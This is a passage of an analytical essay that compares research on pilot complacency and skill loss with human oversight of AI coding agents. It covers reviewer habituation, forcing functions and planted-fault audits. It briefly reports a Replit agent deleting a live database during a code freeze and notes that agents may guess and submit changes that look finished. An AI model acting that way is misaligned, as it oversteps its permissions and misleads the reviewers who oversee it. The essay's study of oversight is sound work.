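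For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system was constant were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a consistently poor system, so predictable performance may make people relax, much as a good record does.

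When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They could evidently recognize a malfunction, but when they had other work to do, they attended to that instead. This suggests that complacency depends heavily on how people divide their attention. The result also limits Bainbridge's point about watching a quiet display, but only slightly, because each session lasted just half an hour.

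These conditions differ from airline flying, where a pilot may work for years without seeing the automation seriously fail. That could make complacency worse in the cockpit than in the laboratory. But a pilot whose life depends on the instruments has a much stronger reason to check them than someone playing a computer simulation.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. It concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams as well as individuals, so a second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, because both pilots may be relying on the same machine.

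"Can't prevent" is a strong conclusion about training, since researchers can test only the kinds that someone has thought of. But the finding about experts matters for any profession that relies on experienced supervisors, including engineers who get used to agent-written code, because maintaining their skills won't necessarily make them check more carefully.

### Which skills airline pilots kept

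In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped all their flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned it well. They became significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

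Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly, but computers do much of the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each flew a full-size simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot working with the experimenters carried out routine requests but did not point out mistakes or offer advice.

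In the hand-flying test, the pilots steered the plane themselves along a route stored in its computer, sometimes with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) and sometimes with only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practiced without the flight director and other aids, but most still flew well. During the approach to the airport area, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases with only basic instruments, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busy minute or so after abandoning a landing. In one hand-flown condition, they missed their assigned speed by more than ten knots in 12 of 32 cases.

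The pilots then had to navigate using radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the plane's position and sets up each stage of the route. All 16 had trained in this earlier in their careers, but none practiced it. The table compares their mistakes with those they made when they only had to fly by hand.

| Task | Attempts with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Stay in line with the runway, flying by hand | 1 of 32 |
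| Stay on the descent path, flying by hand | 2 of 32 |
| Set the final course to the runway, navigating by beacon | 4 of 16 |
| Reach and identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the lowest permitted altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the beacon exercise without a significant error. Nearly all still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned it correctly and 15 reached the beacon. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it. One mistake often led to another. For example, the four pilots who didn't set the final course also flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing.

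Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 12 followed it far enough to stray from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who did not check the faulty altimeter against the others.

In the hardest test, every airspeed reading was wrong. All but one of the pilots slowed down until they triggered a warning that the plane was close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, but only five increased the thrust. Half the pilots went on to trigger four to 13 warnings. These pilots were good at noticing a problem, but many had trouble working out what it was and what to do about it.

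Casner and colleagues tested everyone only once, so their study can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. The most obvious explanation for the results is that pilots remember physical skills better than mental ones, but navigating by beacon may also be harder than steering along a route that the computer supplies. The 1971 experiment makes forgetting a more believable explanation, because it found the same pattern after a known break from flying. Together, the two studies make a reasonably good case that thinking skills need more frequent practice than physical ones.

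Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand with only basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in navigation errors between pilots.

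Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does eventually lose the ability to do it themselves. The correlation doesn't prove this, because pilots who daydream a lot may have been less careful navigators from the start. But it is a plausible explanation of how pilots can work full time and still lose abilities that their job is supposed to exercise, since they get very little practice unless they check the computer's calculations as it works.

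Practice may also need to be more varied than airlines make it. Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues think this training may cover only a few familiar failures, so pilots don't learn a method for dealing with new ones.

### Recent practice and precise flying

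Larger studies have found more decline in hand-flying skill than Casner and colleagues did. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a low-fare airline in the United Kingdom. They had to fly an approach with one engine out, a crosswind and no autopilot, then abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. An examiner judged that 78% flew to the standard the airline wanted and 22% were weaker but still tolerable. All had just completed their annual license check, and none had failed it overall.

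Recent practice predicted how well the pilots flew, but total flying hours did not. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed, which matters because poor speed control has contributed to many accidents. Recent practice accounted for about 19% of the variation in steadiness. Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures of performance. Three or four would probably look significant by chance, but 12 did, and all 12 linked more practice to better or smoother flying. It is less certain that practice caused the improvement, because airline pilots can often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, and those who are good at it may do so more often.

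*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, partly avoids this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. A European airline chose 126 of its pilots at random to fly a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, without autopilot or flight director. *Stirring the Pot* (2018), a follow-up paper by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, gives the pilots' averages, which show that the most experienced pilots were not the ones with the most recent practice.

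| Group | Flying hours in career | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Short-haul pilots stayed closer to the ideal path than long-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew short or long routes predicted precision better than total hours or years since flight school. The main weakness is that the long-haul pilots flew a different aircraft, the Airbus A340, which weighs over four times as much as the short-haul A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but some of the difference in precision may come from the aircraft.

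*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, gives a better idea of how much this matters in practice. It compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, the groups likely to differ most. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed further from the approach path than a license test allows. Nearly all the pilots took part because the airline put the test on their work schedule, so the results don't just describe confident volunteers.

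These findings may be consistent with those from the 747 pilots, because Casner and colleagues counted only approach errors large enough to push the needle on the course display to the end of its scale, while the European researchers also measured smaller deviations. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still land safely. But the results don't support Bainbridge's suggestion that an expert who only monitors may become a beginner again, at least for pilots who learned to fly by hand first and still land the plane several times a month.

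Pilots may misjudge how much manual flying skill they have lost. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought flying automated aircraft had made them worse at manual flying. But the Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled. When they flew five basic maneuvers without automation, their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline license.

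### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings then disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed.

The plane could still fly normally at that point. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never identified the stall, and the plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

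The BEA found that the pilots in this accident had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. It did not report a fault in the autopilot, or find that the crew had forgotten something they once knew. People often cite the accident as a case of automation eroding pilots' skills, but the findings describe missing training rather than skill decay. Automation probably helped cause that gap by making such training seem unnecessary.

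The BEA also pointed to the equipment. The flight director kept reappearing and may have led the pilot to think that holding the nose up was right. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low to be valid. It sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to trigger the warning. Even a well-practiced pilot could have found this confusing.

Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar problem. All of them noticed it, but half then had trouble resolving it. These pilots were in a simulator and knew they were in an experiment, whereas the Air France crew had to react at night over the ocean, with the captain initially away on a rest break.

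### Rules, checks and training

Aviation authorities already limited how long a pilot could go without flying. In the United States, a pilot may make a private flight in clear weather without passengers after almost two years away, but may fly by instruments after no more than six months away. Casner and colleagues trace the shorter limit to the early research on how quickly thinking skills fade.

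US and European rules also require airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged about seven landings in that time, so a typical one would have easily met this requirement, even though long-haul crews flew less precisely. Counting landings also doesn't show whether a pilot can still navigate without the computer.

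As concern about manual flying grew, regulators mostly issued advice. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reviews their response. In 2013 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended including manual flying exercises in every pilot's regular training. The same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stressed that pilots need opportunities to fly by hand. In 2017 it recommended that airlines allow, and even encourage, pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as they safely can on ordinary flights. Since 2019, airline pilots have also had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which a plane departs from its normal attitude or speed.

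Airline pilots take simulator checks at least once a year, but Leonidov found that, as of December 2025, the rules still required no regular manual flying practice between checks. He also found that pilots usually fly manually only for short stretches of a longer exercise during the checks. The European studies suggest that such checks don't replace everyday practice. The pilots Haslbeck and Kirchner tested had four simulator sessions a year, and a quarter of the long-haul captains still broke the license limits.

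Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. Leonidov tries to calculate it with a formula for forgetting, R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R is a pilot's level of skill, t is the time without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. He puts the loss of thinking skills over four months at about 30%, and treats 80% of the original skill as the minimum acceptable level. With those numbers, λ is about 0.09 per month, and a pilot would fall below the minimum after two and a half months without practice.

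But Leonidov attributes the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and so could not have measured a loss over four months. The figure may combine their finding that mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in navigation errors with the four-month break from the 1971 experiment. The formula may still describe forgetting reasonably well, but an airline shouldn't base its training schedule on this estimate.

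### Flying became safer anyway

Despite these problems, airline flying became far safer as automation spread. Around 1970, the world's airlines had several fatal accidents per million flights, and in recent years they have had well under one. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations: the first jets, a second with better autopilots, a third with computer displays and navigation, and a fourth with electronic controls that keep the plane within safe limits. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before.

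Automation doesn't account for all of this improvement. Engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings, air traffic control and crew training also improved, and the newer aircraft have always operated in a safer system. But navigation computers that show crews exactly where they are, and controls that resist dangerous commands, directly address known causes of accidents. According to Leonidov, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, concluded that automation has generally made flying safer while reducing pilots' manual practice.

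The accidents that remain include many in which pilots lost control of the plane. Between 2012 and 2016 there were 30 such accidents. Of these, 27 were fatal, nearly a third of all fatal accidents, and they killed 949 people. In a list of 73 loss-of-control events from 2010 to 2024, Leonidov found that reports on 41 mentioned poor manual flying, late recognition of the problem or wrong use of the controls. Skill decay may not have caused all 41, because the same category would include pilots who never learned to handle the situation or were not watching the instruments. The list also leaves out occasions when a pilot took over from failing automation and prevented an accident.

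Flying can get safer even as pilots get worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose crews face 1,000 dangerous situations in every ten million flights and mishandle 1% of them, causing ten accidents. Automation then prevents 900 of these situations, but crews get less practice and mishandle 3% of the remaining 100. There are now three accidents instead of ten, although crews are three times as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation. If they had kept their skills, there would have been only one accident.

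If automation had prevented only half of the dangerous situations, the less practiced crews would have had 15 accidents, five more than before. Because these crews have lost skill, automation in this example has to prevent more than two thirds of the dangerous situations to reduce the number of accidents.

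## How far does the aviation comparison carry over to software?

Cockpit displays draw the planned route as a magenta line. In 1997, an airline captain called pilots who had come to depend on it "children of the magenta line," according to rud.is' *Are We Becoming Children of the MagentAI?* (2025). Caimito's *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026) applies the phrase to programmers but overstates the analogy by calling it "exact." An autopilot holds a heading that the pilot chose, while an agent that fixes the invented shop's payments also decides how the fix should work. Reviewing code is also easier than monitoring a plane in some ways and harder in others.

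| | Airline pilot | Code reviewer | Who has the easier job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Sometimes seconds | Usually hours | Reviewer |
| Undoing a mistake | Seldom possible | Often possible | Reviewer |
| What to check | A system that rarely fails | Each change, at least in principle | Unclear |
| The automation | Narrow, certified and stable | General, and different every few months | Pilot |
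| Signs of failure | Usually visible | Sometimes hidden for years | Pilot |
| Outside scrutiny | Licenses, regular tests, independent accident investigations | Usually none | Pilot |

### Time to think and a chance to undo

Findings about pilots suddenly taking over from autopilot have little bearing on ordinary code review, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a change can leave it until the next day and ask a colleague. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes to understand what was happening.

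Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that an organization needs few skilled people in reserve, or none, if it can safely postpone a decision or suspend a service. A software shop whose AI reviewer breaks down can stop merging changes for a day. But waiting works only if someone can eventually review the changes, and training a new expert takes far longer than a day.

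Restoring the old version of a program is often quick, but it doesn't undo what the new version did. The shop can remove its faulty retry in minutes, but it still has to find and refund everyone who paid twice. Other damage is permanent. The rud.is essay mentions an agent from Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Backups help only if they are protected from whatever destroys the live data, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure.

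Faster development also makes mistakes harder to undo. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google is changing the work of its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. They warn that when dozens of changes arrive in quick succession, going back to an earlier version may also remove security fixes made since then. They recommend switches that turn off a single feature, and patches that AI writes during an incident. The reviewer's main advantage over the pilot may therefore shrink as agents produce more code.

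### Checking each change

A pilot has little to do while the autopilot works, whereas a reviewer must decide whether to approve each change. That ought to make it harder for the reviewer to stop paying attention. But a reviewer can still approve changes out of habit when faults are rare. The endoscopists described earlier may be a better comparison than pilots.

Engineers can inspect every change without inspecting the whole system. Jarmak notes that in a large organization, neither the agent nor the reviewer looks at the whole codebase. Some teams no longer have a person read every change, which makes their engineers' work more like a pilot's.

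### Automation that doesn't hand over

The Air France crew had to take over at a bad moment, but they knew they had to because the autopilot had disconnected. A coding agent that lacks an important fact may ask for it, or it may guess and submit a change that looks finished. If it guesses, the reviewer has no warning that this change needs an expert.

Airlines can also rehearse many failures because an autopilot does a limited number of things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, because developers build agents to handle varied work without step-by-step instructions. Certification does not guarantee safety. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and its flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. But regulators could then ground every plane of that type until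 Boeing changed the software.

New models come out often, and each may no longer make the mistakes that reviewers worried about. But a reviewer who has learned to spot last year's mistakes may miss this year's. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second reply is only partly convincing, because if agents improve quickly enough, reviewers with outdated habits will miss a larger share of the faults, but there will be far fewer faults to find.

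### Hidden faults and missing investigators

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can usually see it on the instruments, but software can go wrong without any such sign. Papapanagiotou and colleagues acknowledge that conventional monitoring mainly detects types of failure that engineers already know about. Google therefore built Detectr, which searches support requests and social media posts for signs of outages that its monitoring missed. This works when customers notice a problem and complain, but few would report a shop's program that slightly undercharged them.

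Hidden faults also make it hard for a company to know how good its reviewers are, whereas airlines learn more about their pilots by testing them regularly. The rud.is essay criticizes the lack of a regulator that makes technology workers keep up their skills. That lack is broadly real, though aviation's rules are less thorough than they sound. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 government audit which found that the US Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

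The difference in how failures are investigated is probably more important. French investigators published detailed findings about the Air France crew, their training and the plane's equipment, which other airlines could use. Most software companies investigate their own failures and choose what to publish. Outsiders still can't tell whether Amazon adopted its disputed approval rule, let alone whether a reviewer's skill contributed to its outages.

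### Which findings probably transfer

The finding that people check reliable automation too little probably carries over to software. It doesn't depend on anything specific to flying, and it fits what researchers have seen so far in programmers. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the same trade-off in business processes, where routine work improves as automation increases, but people get worse at monitoring it and responding to failures.

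Unused thinking skills probably fade in engineers too. Gan and Gan cite broader research on skill retention in which people lost mental skills, and skills that demand accuracy, faster than physical ones. The most reassuring result from the 747 simulator, that pilots kept much of their ability to steer, is therefore less relevant to software, because programming has almost no physical part.

We can only guess which engineering skills would fade. The 747 pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next when they navigated by radio beacon. An engineer does something a little like this when following a payment through several programs, so that ability might be at risk. But the programmer Malouf thought he had lost only the ability to write a solution and still had the knowledge behind it. This seems to be the opposite of what happened to the pilots, but it may only mean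 that writing code is itself a thinking skill and shouldn't be compared to steering a plane.

Some warnings about engineers are based on the aviation findings. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites research on how AI assistants may weaken people's skills without their noticing. That research builds on the pilot studies by Casner and Ebbatson, so it adds little independent evidence about programmers.

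### Live outages

The closest match to a pilot taking over from autopilot is an engineer dealing with a live outage. For example, an online shop's checkout might stop working at two in the morning, and the engineer on call has to find the cause while customers leave. Review statistics don't measure this skill, so someone can have an excellent record of approving sound changes and still not know what to do when the system fails.

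Even during an outage, an engineer usually has more time than a pilot. Amazon's shopping site was down for about six hours, long enough to call in several colleagues. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, and an engineer can spend the first 15 minutes of an outage doing much the same, although the shop loses sales during that time.

Experience can save a lot of that time. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) explains that engineers who have seen a type of fault before recognize its symptoms and go straight to the likely cause, while newcomers reason from first principles. It compares current AI agents to an engineer hired for a single incident, because they start each incident without that experience. Google's tools are an exception because they look up similar past incidents.

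Engineers used to keep their knowledge current through small repairs. The consulting firm Great Circle (2026) argues that when AI does the daily troubleshooting, an engineer may enter an outage with an understanding of the system that is six months out of date. An odd reading that the engineer would once have noticed then looks normal. This is comprehension debt, since the engineer's general skill may be intact, and its effects appear during an outage, when there is least time to read the code.

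Automation can remove practice where engineers need it most. *DrP* (2025) describes a platform at Meta that investigates failures automatically. In three test scenarios, it cut the steps an engineer had to take by a factor of four in the simplest case and 20 in the most complex, leaving only a result to read. Junior engineers can now handle complex investigations, which Meta rightly counts as a benefit, but they do very little of the investigating themselves.

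*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that an AI system resolved well-understood network incidents about a hundred times faster than people did, which freed engineers to work on new kinds of failure. According to InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), participants in a discussion organized by Uptime Labs call this division of work the "leftover principle". They worry that people will be left with the hardest incidents after losing the easier ones they used to learn from.

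It isn't clear how often people still have to step in. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examined 189 incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. The incidents predate today's agents, and the figure was probably too high even then, because engineers have little reason to write up a problem that automation fixed quietly.

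AI can also advise the engineer during an outage. InfoQ describes research in which people did substantially better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, and significantly worse with a wrong one. Suppose engineers fix 60% of outages within an hour on their own, 80% with a correct diagnosis and 30% with a wrong one. The advice then helps on average only if it is right more than 60% of the time. An AI system could easily be right that often across all outages but not on the unusual ones it passes to people.

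A wrong diagnosis can be believable. According to daily.dev, Anthropic engineer Alex Palcuie described a case in which Claude diagnosed a shortage of capacity when the real problem was a broken cache. A cache stores results so that computers don't have to work them out again, so a broken one can make a system look overloaded. An engineer who accepted the diagnosis might add computers and leave the cache broken. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but someone still has to notice when they do.

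Engineers seem keen to hand diagnosis over to AI. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6% of 101 respondents who discussed infrastructure and operations wanted AI to help them identify the affected services and likely causes during an incident. They also insisted that people keep control of changes to live systems. If diagnosis is the skill most likely to fade, this arrangement would leave engineers in charge of a decision they are less and less able to make. That is an inference from pilots, and no published study appears to have tested experienced engineers on simulated outages before and after months of relying on AI.

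Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They say that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive", and that engineers should design the limits within which AI acts. They can point to a randomized comparison in which an AI-generated guess at the cause cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. AI-powered investigation dashboards cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, has worked on thousands of incidents and can fix minor ones without approval.

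But Google's system still relies on the skills that its engineers say aren't worth preserving. AI Operator passes an incident to a person when it can't find the cause. Google also compares an agent's decisions with answers that human experts have verified before it lets the agent act alone. To collect more of those answers, the company shows engineers suggested descriptions of what they did to fix an incident and asks them to accept, change or reject each one. If engineers accepted the descriptions out of habit, mistakes would enter the data that Google uses to decide whether its agents are safe.

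### Flying became safer, so will software?

Optimists can point out that flying became much safer even though pilots lost some skills. A simulation by Gan and Gan shows that the same could happen in software. In their model, an organization uses an automated checker that is unavailable about a fifth of the time. The organization can also spend resources on keeping its people in practice, but this is less worthwhile when the checker is better.

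| Simulated result | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails after a long working spell | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the stronger checker, people are nearly helpless when it first fails, yet the organization misses far fewer errors overall. These results come from a model, not from real teams, and assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If a major software change both disabled the checker and introduced new faults, errors would be more common while the checker was down. Other things being equal, the stronger checker would lose its advantage if about 40% of all errors arrived during such outages.

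Whether software follows aviation depends partly on volume. Cockpit automation didn't suddenly multiply the number of flights, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that some organizations hope AI will quadruple the number of changes they make. If it did, the number of faults that escape per change would have to fall by 75% to keep monthly failures level. AI reviewers and better agents might achieve that, but current failure data don't show that they have.

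Aviation also didn't rely on automation alone. *AI-supported Software Engineering*, a talk about what programmers can learn from aviation, credits aviation's safety record to learning how people and machines work best together and what happens when they don't. Airlines still use two pilots, and Communications of the ACM reports that computer scientists and human factors experts have warned against replacing one of them with AI. Many software teams, by contrast, now merge more changes without review.

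Software companies can experiment more easily than airlines. They can release a change to 1% of their customers and withdraw it within minutes, whereas an airline can't try a risky procedure on 1% of its flights. Google could measure the effect of its AI-generated guesses because it has enough incidents to run a randomized comparison. The optimists' case is therefore strongest for large companies that release changes gradually and measure the results, and weakest for small teams and for faults that gradual releases don't reveal, such as the double charge.

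Aviation has been automated long enough to test Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. Airliners have had computer displays and navigation for decades, and flying kept getting safer as pilots who had started without them retired. This is evidence for the optimists' view. But new pilots still learn by flying small planes by hand and must pass a flight test to get a license, while a programmer can start with agents on the first day and never work without them.

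## What would keep human review strong?

Hardly any studies have tested whether the proposed remedies for lost skill, lapsed attention or lack of time work for experienced engineers. The best evidence for several of them comes from research on cockpits and airports, and from a laboratory task about food.

### Practice for engineers who rely on agents

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it. A company could ask each senior engineer to spend half a day a week, or 10% of a 40-hour week, building or repairing something without AI. The best evidence for such practice comes from aviation, where pilots who had recently flown more approaches by hand flew more steadily. Nobody has shown that half a day is enough for an engineer, or that it improves reviewing code as well as writing it.

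Engineers also learn nothing about the company's own payment code from a practice exercise. Some teams therefore reserve their riskiest code for people. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner's rule that a person must write any code that touches security, authentication or core data structures, and a lead engineer must review it. This gives engineers practice and understanding where failure would do the most harm. But it could also make the code worse, because an engineer who is out of practice may forget to handle the lost reply, which a current agent would have handled. It would be safer for the engineer to write the code first and then ask AI reviewers to find faults in it. This is slow, and no published comparison shows whether it lets fewer defects through.

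Practice at diagnosing faults takes less time. A team can keep a copy of a program as it was before an old outage, give an engineer the first complaint, and ask for the cause. Because the team already knows the answer, the engineer learns within the hour what they missed, which seldom happens in ordinary review. Jarmak recommends budgeting practice for anyone expected to handle rare failures, since "a name in an escalation table does not preserve operational skill." This advice extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants, and nobody has measured the benefit in software. The exercises should vary, because airline pilots who had practiced with puzzling instrument readings handled new failures no better than other pilots.

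*Agents That Teach*, a July 2026 proposal from Accenture, tries to build learning into ordinary work instead. Its prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent and records what the agent changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the engineer already knows. If it finds a likely gap, it queues a question for the engineer to answer when convenient. If the answer is weak, SHIELD gives a short lesson about that change and then checks that the engineer has understood it. None of this interrupts the engineer's work, but the engineer can also ignore it.

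In the proposal's example, an agent changes how long a payment program waits between attempts after a failure, and SHIELD asks the engineer to explain the idea behind the change. But SHIELD draws its questions from the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning doesn't mention a lost reply, the engineer probably won't get a question about one. SHIELD can also start by assuming that engineers know every idea in the code they have written themselves, so it could skip the knowledge that a senior engineer is losing. The design seems better suited to people learning something new, and its makers had not yet tested it with users.

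### Getting reviewers to think before they approve

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Of those who answered a question about relying on AI, 46% said they worried at least half the time that this reliance had made their own review insufficient. Developers had found ways to deal with inaccurate or wordy AI comments, but they offered no helpful strategy for avoiding overreliance.

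Psychologists have tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and asking a doctor to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In code review, an engineer might have to write down what could go wrong with the shop's retry before seeing the AI reviewer's comments.

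Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice in an experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

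| | Followed the wrong advice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did far better. Across all the questions, people did about equally well with a forcing function (57%) and without one (56%), so the forcing functions probably led to fewer right answers when the advice was good. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

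When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. As Jarmak points out, a company that judges such a tool only by user satisfaction will tend to remove the part that helps people when the AI is wrong.

These participants spent about 15 minutes on an unfamiliar task, but an engineer who answers the same question 20 times a day may learn to type something meaningless. Jarmak suggests asking for specific evidence, and only where careless approval is both likely and harmful. An engineer can say yes to "Have you reviewed this?" without thinking, but "What happens if the bank took the first payment?" is hard to answer without considering the lost reply. Reviewers also need time to answer. Jarmak cites pathology research in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though no more frequent.

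Yu and colleagues propose three measures against habituation but have tested none of them. The first is to rotate reviewers so that no one person handles too many of the agents' changes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with training people to recognize their own fatigue. Rotation has a serious drawback if it sends changes to people who don't know the system, so a team should probably rotate payment changes, for example, only among engineers who understand payments.

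The second measure is an extra check whenever one reviewer approves many changes in a row. Even a careful reviewer can have a long run of approvals. If 95% of changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving all of the next 20. If only 80% deserve it, the chance is about 1%. A team therefore needs a rough idea of how often its agents make mistakes before it can decide how long a run is suspicious.

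The third is to show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects found later. They need the defect data because approval rates also rise when agents improve.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

Counting later defects is slow, and it leaves out any that nobody has found. A company could instead put known faults into some changes and see how many its reviewers catch.

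Airports already do something similar. Real weapons rarely appear in passengers' bags, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this gives screeners more threats to find, frequent feedback and a score. Screeners at the airport they studied caught 88% of the planted items on average. Under European rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they score too low.

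However, when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images, they judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The share of images with such problems was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners may partly learn to recognize the fakes, in which case the 88% overstates how many real weapons they would find. The research also did not test whether planting images makes screeners better at finding real threats.

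A software team could plant a fault, such as a retry that creates a new payment number for each attempt, among the real changes sent for review. An automatic block would prevent the change from being merged even if the reviewer approved it, and the reviewer would be told about the fault immediately after deciding. Everyone should know that the team plants faults, but not where. The airport's experience suggests basing the faults on real incidents in the team's own system. If one AI model writes them all, reviewers may learn to recognize its style.

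Planting faults takes up reviewers' time and requires someone experienced to prepare them. The results are also a poor guide to individual skill. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults on average could score anywhere from 40% to 80% on 24 planted ones by luck. A team can therefore learn about its reviewers as a group much sooner than it can fairly rank them. No published trial appears to have shown that planted faults improve code review, but they would measure detection directly.

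### Giving reviewers less to read

The developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues typically spent six to ten hours a week reviewing. Those who used AI to help did not report less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because people with the most to review are the most likely to try it. When asked for the two measures other than AI that helped most, 27% put authors reviewing their own changes first, and 26% chose giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. Only 11% chose blocking oversized changes, and 11% chose assigning more people or hours. These are opinions about what helps, not measured results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* says that researchers still need to find out which kinds of evidence from authors improve review.

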